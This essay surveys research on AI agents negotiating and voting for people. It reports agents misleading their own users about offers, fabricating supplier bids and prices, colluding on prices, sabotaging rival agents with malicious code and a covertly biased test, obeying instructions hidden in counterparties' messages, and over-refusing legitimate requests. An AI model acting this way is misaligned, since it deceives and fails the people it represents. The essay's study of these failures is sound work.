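A *fiduciary* is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first within a particular relationship, as a lawyer must for a client. The case for designing AI agents as fiduciaries is that Ruth gives her proxy private information and the power to make commitments for her, but she can't read every message, and no instructions could cover every trick a buyer might try. An open-ended duty of loyalty covers what her checks and instructions miss. Microsoft similarly argues in *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of negotiating agents, that agents acting for users should ultimately meet standards like those for attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers.

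Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection in 2019, before these agents existed. They argued that a for-profit platform can't reconcile loyalty to its users with its duty to shareholders. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises their position as a concern that calling platforms fiduciaries might do little except hold off more far-reaching regulation. The conflict is obvious if a proxy's maker earns a commission on every sale, but milder if Ruth pays a subscription. The law also holds investment managers to duties towards their clients, even though they have shareholders too. The objection is therefore stronger against simply calling a proxy's maker a fiduciary than against specific rules, such as a ban on undisclosed commissions.

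Any such duty would have to fall on a company or a person, because under the Restatement a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be a legal agent. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Under a federal law of 2000, using an electronic agent doesn't invalidate a contract as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If Ruth's proxy sells her bicycle for $260, as its instructions allow, she almost certainly has to hand it over.

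Whether the sale at $210 binds Ruth is a harder question. A human agent who exceeds their instructions can still bind the principal if the principal gave the buyer good reason to believe that the agent had permission. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. Ruth sent the proxy out to sell, and a buyer normally can't see a seller's private limits, so a court that applied the same idea to software might well side with the buyer. But this proxy had told Owen that $220 was her minimum. The leak hurt Ruth's price, though it might also help her get out of the sale, because it gave Owen a reason to doubt that the proxy could accept $210.

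Courts have dealt with related cases. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To assess one side's argument that the trades were a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. That approach suits programs that follow fixed rules, but nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In both cases a company had deployed the software. A consumer whose proxy ignores her instructions deserves more sympathy than those companies, but it is unclear whether she has a better legal defence.

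### The price of one sentence

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench contains 1,764 scenarios, made by playing 252 situations against seven tactics each. The situations range from medical bills and rent to the sale of a used item. In many such tests a language model plays the counterparty, so an agent's result depends partly on how well its opponent happened to bargain. Liu scripted the counterparty instead. A language model can word its messages, but a fixed formula decides its offers:

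1. It opens with an offer that favours its own side.
2. After each rejection or counter-offer, it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its current limit, and it accepts any proposal within that limit.
3. Its limit becomes more generous if the agent shares relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or finds a genuine way to escalate.
4. If the agent reveals its principal's reservation value, the counterparty offers exactly that and stays there.

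Because the formula is the same for everyone, Liu could replay a negotiation with one sentence added and measure what the sentence cost. The measure is a normalised surplus:

surplus = (*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*)

Here *v* is the value of the deal, *r* is the reservation value and *v*\* is the best result a faithful agent could reach. If the best possible price for Ruth's bicycle is $280, a sale at $262 scores 0.70 and a sale at $220 scores 0.

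Liu first tested a rule-based agent with no language model. It shared harmless evidence, revealed nothing private, escalated when the other side claimed to have made a final offer, and asked before accepting anything that needed approval. It achieved *faithful success* in 92% of the test scenarios, meaning it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Its average surplus was 0.70. Liu then added one sentence stating the principal's limit and changed nothing else. Every deal was then made at exactly that limit, and the average surplus fell to 0.00.

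The drop to zero follows from the fourth rule, so it is a worst case. Liu notes that language models playing the counterparty often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Adding a similar sentence to the first message of two language-model agents lowered their surplus by about 0.3, in cases where they reached a deal with and without the sentence and had kept the secret without it. The 92% is also a generous target, because Liu wrote the rule-based agent with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

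Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across the 17 language models. Models that closed more deals also tended to represent their principals better, but 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach, so a closed deal was poor evidence of good conduct. Most models respected the principal's limit far better than they kept it secret. The models revealed it in 2% to 80% of episodes and made deals beyond it in 1% to 26%. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

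False deadlines and invented company policies hardly changed the breach rate, but instructions hidden in the counterparty's message raised it by 16 percentage points. Models complied with the hidden instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. A language model receives Ruth's instructions and Owen's messages in the same stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence from him for an order it should obey.

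A more reliable defence is to take some decisions away from the model. Liu added ordinary code that checked every binding step taken by one model, Qwen3.5-9B, against the mandate. This eliminated deals beyond the limit and cut breaches of authority from 12% of episodes to 2%. The model still revealed private information in more than half of its episodes, because the code didn't check its messages. A guard like this could stop Ruth's proxy from selling at $210, but not from telling Owen about the divorce.

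Liu tested no closed frontier models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and no open model above 120 billion parameters. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best proxy Ruth could use in late 2026 would perform.

### Leaking secrets or refusing the user

An agent that refused every request would never leak anything, and it would be useless. Li and Shi designed PrincipalBench to catch both problems. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for phone calls and billing disputes, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark has 75 items covering six kinds of failure:

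- *Leakage*: the agent reveals a fact it was told to withhold.
- *Capitulation*: it gives up the principal's stated position under pressure.
- *Posture*: it hints that the principal is eager or flexible.
- *Authoring*: it keeps the secret in conversation but puts it in a document, such as the listing for the bicycle.
- *Moderation*: it exposes somebody else's secret, such as the name of a witness in a workplace investigation.
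- *Over-refusal*: it turns down a harmless request that its principal wants it to fulfil. In one item, a baker tells the agent to share a sourdough recipe with a colleague, and the agent fails if it declines.

Li and Shi compared 13 models on a core set of 36 items. Nine had harmful outcomes in at most 19.5% of cases. One, GLM-4.6, came out at 46%. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, ranged from 54% to 75%, and they failed in a different way from the nine:

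| | Nine models with the least harm | Three models with the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to carry out a legitimate request | 14% | 67% |
| Revealed a withheld fact | 12% | 3% |

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three worst models first. The same pattern held on 24 new items, where these models failed to carry out legitimate requests 82% of the time. However, all of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The problem also seems specific to certain releases, since Qwen3-32B was among the nine good models and the newer Qwen3.5-27B did worst of all.

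A simple model shows why an agent that leaks less tends to refuse more. Suppose the agent gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off. Ruth's own requests score 0 on average and Owen's attempts to extract secrets score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the agent is better at telling them apart, so Owen's attempts score 3 on average.

| Cut-off | Ruth's requests refused | Owen's attempts that succeed | Owen's attempts that succeed, better agent |
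|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strict) | 31% | 7% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.5 (lenient) | 7% | 31% | 7% |

Moving the cut-off only exchanges one failure for the other. With better discrimination, the agent can have fewer of both.

The first of two remedies Li and Shi tried was a prompt with seven rules, which tell the agent to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger, to refuse without naming what it is withholding, and to keep its offers strictly inside the principal's limits. In one run, the rules cut harmful outcomes for Qwen3-32B from 25% to 12%. The three models that refused too much mostly got worse, presumably because the warning about strangers made them even more suspicious. The rules also led the agent to mistake its own principal for the stranger. In 12 cases chosen to provoke this mistake, it refused 9 times, and adding a label that stated who was speaking cut that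 to 3.

The second remedy was distillation, in which Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match the word-by-word predictions of a larger one that had the seven rules in its prompt. Harmful outcomes fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108, but a second language model's judgments of the same conversations showed almost no improvement. Further rounds of training reduced one kind of failure but increased another.

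In Liu's results, the seven rules reduced the share of episodes in which Qwen3.5-9B revealed private information from 54% to 35%. But the share of episodes that ended in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell from 30% to 23%.

Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural because neither more training data nor reinforcement learning overcame it. Some evidence suggests the limit lies instead in the methods they tried. The label helped because it gave the agent information it lacked, much like the better agent in the table. With both the rules and the label, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no harmful outcomes on the 36 core items, but this was a single run and could be luck.

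Huang and colleagues got better results by training agents against a simulated opponent. The opponent reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct the user's private facts from it. The agent's reward is:

reward = *U* − 0.5*L*

*U* measures progress on the user's task, and *L* is the share of private information the opponent recovers, weighted towards the more damaging facts. Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges and raised task performance by up to 11 points. If the agents had learned to refuse everything, their task performance should have fallen. Huang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of the user's own requests the way Li and Shi did, so the results don't show that the trade-off has gone, but they make a fixed limit less likely.

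Agents that bargain hard can also be less honest. According to Li and Shi, Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently made it more dishonest. Leaving that training out made Claude Opus 4.8 more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. When Hua and colleagues trained their small model to imitate examples of haggling, it almost stopped revealing the buyer's target price, but it also began to quote market prices, some of which it had made up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a more capable model, Claude Opus 5, fabricated supplier bids while it ran a simulated vending business.

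### How frontier models do

In May 2026, Microsoft tested four widely available models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each had to arrange meetings for one user and buy products for another. Microsoft scored the outcome by the share of the available value that the agent won for its user, so selling Ruth's bicycle for $220 would score 0 and selling it for $280 would score 1. A second score, *due diligence*, measured how often the agent did what a sensible negotiator would do at that point, such as checking the facts first or opening with a favourable offer.

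The models nearly always completed the task, but when they bought products, they paid close to the worst price their user would accept. In 95% of these tasks, GPT-4.1 neither bargained carefully nor got a good price. The other three models bargained carefully in about 90% of theirs and still got poor prices. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for its user raised its average score by only 0.12. The models did better at scheduling, where Gemini 3 Flash followed a good process and got a good result in 90% of tasks.

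By August, Hua and colleagues had adapted the buying task for their own study, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 on it. The adapted version must have been much easier, because GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 on it after scoring close to zero on the original in May. The high scores are therefore not good evidence that models improved that much in three months. Comparing models within the later study is more informative. GPT-5.5 scored 0.746 on haggling over Craigslist listings and GPT-5.2 scored 0.577, so frontier models do seem to be getting better at bargaining. Keeping secrets is a separate skill, and Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 revealed a tenant's budget and lease constraints while negotiating the rent.

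In all of these tests the user is mostly absent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult and who had to approve the final deal. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, took part in 11,200 negotiations across seven games, one of them the sale of a bicycle. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, and 12.4% more in the bicycle game. About half of the average gain came from a conversation at the start. A user who answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain.

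With a user present, the agents also made false or misleading statements to the counterparty, and committed similar misconduct, about twice as often. In 14.3% of games an agent misled or unfairly pressured its own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. An agent with no user to talk to can't do this, so the figure doesn't show that a user's presence makes agents more dishonest in general. But it does mean that the approval step meant to protect Ruth can rest on false information. Pan and colleagues found no link between this misconduct and the agents' earnings, so Ruth couldn't detect it by looking at the price. A proxy service could copy the counterparty's latest offer from the log into every approval request, so that Ruth would see Owen's actual offer of $210 next to the proxy's claim of $230.

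## Markets in which proxies trade with each other

Suppose Ruth has sold the bicycle and moved, and wants to have a party in her new flat. The party is worth $60 to her. Her upstairs neighbour, Malik, works early shifts, and a noisy night would cost him $40 in lost sleep. The building's rules require quiet after ten unless the neighbours agree. If Ruth pays Malik $50 to put up with the noise, each gains $10.

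But first she has to find out who would mind, agree on a sum with Malik, and trust him not to complain afterward. If that costs the two of them $30 in time and awkwardness, more than the $20 they stand to gain, the party won't happen. If their proxies can do the same work for $1, the party goes ahead and the two of them keep $19 of the gain.

Economists call the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal *transaction costs*. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were zero, neighbours would settle problems such as noise and smoke by bargaining privately. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could bring the costs close to zero. He thinks that governments impose blunt rules largely because millions of people can't negotiate with one another, and that bargaining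 between personal agents could replace many of those rules.

In one of his examples, a family with an asthmatic child and their neighbours have agents that charge diesel trucks a fee to drive down their residential street. Each truck's agent either pays or chooses another route. If a woman in labour needs the quickest way to hospital, the agents waive the fee. In another example, 10,000 people living near a factory band together almost instantly and name the price at which they would accept more pollution. Today they would struggle even to find one another, while the factory already has lawyers, so easier bargaining would help the weaker side more.

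In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also expect agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. But they expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and they leave the net effect open. A reader's comment on Krier's essay adds that the effort something takes can carry useful information. AI has made it trivial to send hundreds of tailored job applications, so employers can now learn little from an application about whether the applicant wants the job. Similarly, Malik can tell from Ruth's knock on his door that the party matters to her, but he couldn't tell that from an automatic request if every flat in the building sent him one every weekend.

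### Rights, holdouts and things without a price

Easy bargaining doesn't settle who has to pay whom. If the building's rules allowed parties, Malik would offer at most $40 to stop this party, and Ruth would want at least $60 to give it up. The party would go ahead as before, but Malik would get nothing for his lost sleep, leaving him $50 worse off than under the quiet rule.

The starting rule can also determine whether the party happens. Suppose Malik is short of money and could pay only $15 for a quiet night, but wouldn't give one up for less than $80. Ruth's $60 can't buy his consent under the quiet rule, and his $15 can't buy hers under the noisy rule, so the party happens only under the second rule. Krier accepts this and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. Krier would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries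 and let democratic politics change them. That is a sensible place to start, but any unfairness in those rights would carry over into the proxies' bargains.

A second objection is that some people will withhold consent to get more money. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, the last one to sign can demand a very large sum. Krier suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately tells the software the lowest sum they would accept, and the software makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says that owners wouldn't gain by overstating their minimum, because everyone receives the same price.

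Whether he is right depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose nine owners would accept $5,000 and the tenth wants $10,000. If all ten must agree and receive the same amount, each must get $10,000. The tenth owner could claim to want $12,000 and would get it, provided the developer could afford $120,000 in total. If the developer instead named a fixed sum that owners could only accept or refuse, they would gain nothing by lying, but a single refusal would stop the project.

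Krier's other safeguard is a fee based on the value an owner claims. At 1% a year, somebody who says a $400,000 house is worth $10 million to them would owe $100,000 instead of $4,000. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also be a burden on a widower who sincerely doesn't want to leave at any ordinary price.

Proxies that make bargaining easier also make threats easier. If the rules allow parties, Ruth can announce one she doesn't want and charge Malik up to $40 to cancel it, and a proxy could do this to the whole building every Friday. The club and the fee wouldn't stop her, because she isn't exaggerating the value of anything. The building would need a rule against such threats. Krier similarly leaves it to the state to prevent coercion, enforce contracts and limit what agents may do.

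For things people refuse to price, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes a second mode of negotiation in which everyone has an equal vote whatever their wealth. He would have the state prohibit catastrophic risks, such as a recipe for a deadly pathogen. Somebody still has to decide which questions go to the market and which to a vote, and a rich resident who expects to lose the vote will prefer the market.

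### Project Deal

Krier's argument assumes that agents can find and close worthwhile deals for people they hardly know. Anthropic tested this on a small scale in Project Deal, which it ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published in April 2026. It recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack and closed deals without consulting anyone.

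Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey. In the real market, which had only Opus agents, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met to hand over the goods.

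| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | about 7 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a 1-to-7 scale | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |

The median price was $12, so the stronger model was worth about a fifth of a typical price to either the buyer or the seller. In one case, the same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The difference of two deals may matter even more, since each person in the real market took part in only 5.4 deals on average. Some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of people represented by Haiku, since most items could be sold only once.

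People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference, but the ratings make sense because somebody who gets $38 for a broken bicycle can't see that another agent would have got $65.

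Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to around $1. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard paid no less than other buyers.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by contrast, people wrote their agents' instructions themselves, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Who had written the instructions often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared. The study calls skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency". In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everybody and turned their answers into instructions, which may have made differences in this skill matter less. If so, a good interview would help the users who are worst at writing prompts.

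The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from Anthropic, an AI company, who traded with colleagues for small sums that the company had mostly given them, so they had little reason to cheat. 46% said they would pay for such a service. The experiment is good evidence that agents can run a small market among colleagues, but weak evidence about a market where professional sellers try to exploit them.

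### Larger and less friendly markets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated sales of electronics, cars and houses at realistic prices. It compared mismatched pairs of models with a pair in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides. Weaker buyers paid up to 2% more, which is $400 on a $20,000 car, and weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less.

Some agents also made mistakes that few people would make. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. When the budget was high, agents tended to accept the first price below it, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the list price. A user who sets a high spending cap as a precaution may therefore get a worse deal.

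Those models are now old, and newer work suggests that the blunders become rarer but the unequal splits remain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group never.

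Stronger models created more value, but they didn't always get a larger share of it. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model was the worst seller against the other companies' best models, keeping 27% of the gains. Liang and Xu conclude that Project Deal's result holds within one company's range of models but not across companies. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained. Ruth therefore can't pick a good negotiator by choosing the model with the best scores in mathematics or coding.

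Liang and Xu also told the agents on both sides how much each side would lose from delay. These figures explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the agents split the gains. An agent whose instructions make it patient can wait for a better offer, which may help it more than a vague order to be tough.

Before a proxy can negotiate, it has to find somebody to negotiate with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers wanted particular dishes or building work, along with extras such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, but did worse when the agents had to search for themselves.

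When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, giving it a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones.

This is a problem for Krier's argument, because easy bargaining helps only if agents use it to compare offers. If Owen's proxy buys the first bicycle it is offered, sellers will compete to reply quickly instead of cutting their prices. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of replying first by holding all proposals until a deadline and releasing them together. Models have improved a great deal since this experiment, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the harm from extra choice came partly from their own design.

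### When loyal agents make a bad market

A market can fail even if every proxy is competent and faithful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight selling agents. Each had the same wholesale cost and was told to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

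Suppose three shops each pay $10 for a bicycle lamp and 100 people want one. If the shops compete on price, they make almost no profit. If they all charge $15, each makes about $167. The agents in Anthropic's game had a private channel. They began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Each agent was serving its own shop well, but Owen could face a price of $15 at every shop even if his proxy bargained perfectly.

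Removing the private channel didn't help, because the agents watched the public list of prices and matched one another to the penny. This makes the problem harder for the law as well as for engineers, since American competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but rivals who only observe and match each other's prices usually don't break it.

Collusion is probably harder among hundreds of people who each sell one bicycle and never meet again, because nobody can punish a seller who undercuts the rest. But their proxies might all run on the same model, and copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. Proxies with different personal layers should vary more, but Anthropic still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

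Similar agents can also crowd one another out. Anthropic gave agents a shared system that could run only a limited number of jobs. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Asking often was reasonable for each agent because requests were free. A small charge for each request would discourage this, but it would also restore some of the transaction costs that proxies are supposed to remove.

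A third experiment shows what can happen when nobody has settled the default rights. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the system and wrote malicious code to shut down their rivals' work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, and several times the agents agreed to test which version ran best and let the winner keep the program.

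That trend is encouraging, and the truces closely resemble the bargains Krier hopes for. But Mythos 5 often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and in one episode the agent working in the language Rust privately looked for a test that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. Unlike Ruth and Malik's proxies, which start from a rule about quiet after ten, Anthropic's agents had no such rule and no owner to ask.

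### A negotiator for everyone, but not an equal one

Whether proxies narrow inequality depends partly on who did the bargaining before. Suppose Ruth rents from a large company, and the most she would pay is $60 a month above the least it would accept. Without help, she signs the standard lease and gets perhaps $6 of that. A mediocre proxy might get her $20, even against the company's better agent. But if she and Owen would have split the $60 from the bicycle evenly by haggling in person, she might get only $25 once Owen has the stronger agent. Proxies are most likely to help people who now face professionals alone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* similarly argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

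People without an agent might lose out, though the evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market with 200 customers and six sellers. The sellers charged a low daily rate and made up the difference with fees, including one for an extra that customers had to cancel online before a deadline. Economists have long warned about such markets. If assistants help half the customers avoid the fees, sellers may raise the daily rate for everybody, so the other half pay more.

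Huang and Xiao gave assistants to half the customers. These customers saved $13.70 a day if sellers didn't react. When sellers reacted, they raised the daily rate but cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70 a day. A forecast based on the economists' warning was that customers without assistants would lose $3.60 a day. In the simulation they lost $0.40 a day, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

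The result depended on how sellers set their fees, and in other versions of the market the unassisted customers did lose. The simulated customers read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas studies of real shoppers find that at most 1% open a licence agreement. Real customers without an agent may therefore be easier to exploit.

A proxy can also benefit the people its user trades with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI system that could advise them, comment on their ideas or act for them. Only the version that acted for people significantly increased the group's total gains, and it also raised the gains of unassisted trading partners by 21.6%. It proposed trades that were better for both sides, whereas people who only received advice often changed or ignored it. Yet only 19% of participants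 liked the version that acted for them best, compared with 44% for the version that advised them. Trades that benefit both sides were possible because the chips were worth different amounts to different people, and there is much less room for them when two sides haggle over a single price.

Repeated trading could widen the gaps. In *Market-Bench* (2026), 20 agents competed as traders, and a small group kept increasing its capital while most struggled to break even. The simulation covered one market and ran for only six steps, so it is weak evidence of how far such gaps would grow.

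Krier expects agents to become so cheap that wealth hardly matters, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiating agent does worse when the other side has a better one, which isn't true of a phone. Until agents become that cheap, Krier would have governments or charities fund basic ones for people who can't afford them, through either vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools or an allowance of computing that people could use as they liked.

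He also expects competition to protect users, because they can easily leave an agent that serves them badly. Project Deal is evidence against this, since the people with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair and had no obvious reason to leave. Ruth could get an agent with a voucher and still not know whether it was any good. An independent tester could help by running every agent through the same sales and publishing the share of the available gains each won. It would have to test them against several companies' models, because an agent that does well against one may do badly against another.

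## Proxies in politics: consultation, deliberation and voting

Krier would settle some questions by a vote that counts everyone equally, so a richer person's proxy couldn't simply pay to win. Suppose Ruth's new city wants to replace the parking on her street with a bicycle lane and plans a local ballot on it. Her proxy could help in four roles, each requiring more trust than the one before.

| Role | What the proxy does | What it must know | Who can check it |
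|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains the plan and how it bears on her priorities | The plan, the voting rules and the issues she cares about | Ruth, and anyone who tests the same model |
| Consultation | Sends the council a comment in her name | Her opinion and her reasons for it | Ruth, if she reads it first, and the council, which can write back to her |
| Deliberation | Bargains with other residents' agents over a compromise text | Which changes she would accept, including ones nobody has proposed yet | Ruth, once there is a text to read |
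| Voting | Casts her vote | What she would choose after hearing the arguments | Ruth, if she sees the vote in time, and nobody else if the ballot is secret |

Ruth can still find out before the ballot if the proxy has explained the plan badly, but she usually can't take back a wrong vote, and the whole street has to live with the result.

### Informing voters

Many people already use AI in the first role. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterm elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practicalities of voting. In October, 14% of their answers were wrong or out of date,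 including about one in three from Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The test doesn't show how many people missed their chance to vote, since voters may ask different questions or check the answers. But these errors are serious because they can keep someone from voting, even if the agent represents their politics accurately. They are also the easiest to fix, because election offices publish the right answers and a proxy could quote them.

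Advice on whom to vote for is harder to check. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and had it recommend a party to each. The views covered taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change. Atkinson and Saproza scored how well each party fitted each voter:

fit = −Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|

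Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, on a scale from 1 to 11, zᵢ is the party's position according to experts, and wᵢ is how important the voter finds the issue, from 1 to 5. A party that matches the voter on every issue scores 0. If a party is 2 points away from her on an issue she rates 5, and 4 points away on one she rates 1, it scores −(5 × 2 + 1 × 4) = −14.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party that fitted them better than the one they had chosen. Its advice risked a worse fit in just over 10% of cases. The benefit was largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who seldom use websites that match voters to parties.

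However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. No single voter could detect this, because the AfD might be the best fit for her. The pattern appears only when somebody tests the model on thousands of voters. A proxy could avoid much of the problem by matching voters to parties with a published formula and using the language model to explain the issues. Ruth could then adjust the formula if she cares about something it omits, such as trust in the party's leader.

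### Speaking in a consultation

To write to the council for Ruth, the proxy needs her reasons as well as her opinion. Suppose she supports the bicycle lane but wants the city to keep one disabled parking bay, because her father visits and can't walk far. A proxy that has only been told she likes cycling will send a comment much like many others and leave out her father's need for the bay, which the council couldn't have guessed.

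The council may also use AI to read the comments. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that summarising models learn mostly from formal writing, such as news articles and government reports. They may therefore misread or overlook informal comments from marginalised groups and favour people who know how officials write. A proxy could help by rewriting Ruth's complaint in the style the council uses. But it might remove the details that made the comment useful, and if everybody's proxy did the same, the council would learn little about how strongly people feel. Attaching Ruth's own words to the rewritten version would preserve some of the lost detail and feeling. Mistakes can usually be fixed, because a comment doesn't bind anyone and Ruth can send a correction.

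### Bargaining over a text

Deliberation is harder because the text keeps changing, so the proxy has to predict how Ruth would react to wording she has never seen. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to do one part of this. They used data from sessions in which groups of three to five people in Britain discussed a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income:

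1. Each person writes an opinion.
2. An AI mediator drafts a statement that the group might agree on.
3. Each person writes a critique of the draft, without seeing anyone else's.
4. The mediator revises the statement.

Jarrett and colleagues replaced participants with models only in the third step. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reproduce the critiques of 1,828 people, and tested them on 462 others who had discussed different questions. For each person, the model received the question, the draft, the person's opinion and what they had written about other questions. Replacing the writing on other questions with demographic facts worked much worse, and adding the facts to that writing made almost no difference.

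Jarrett and colleagues argue that copying a person's words exactly is the wrong test of a representative. It is too strict, because the representative can use a different style without changing the outcome. It is also too lenient, because a small difference in one message can grow as the discussion continues. They propose to compare outcomes instead:

gap = max over τ, Q of L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

Here ω is the outcome when the real people take part and ω′ is the outcome when models replace some or all of them. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, τ is the procedure that turns their messages into an outcome, E is an average over many runs, and L measures the difference. A perfect representative has a gap of zero for every procedure and every Q under consideration. The experiment used one procedure, the mediator, and another model estimated how much each participant would agree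 with the final statement.

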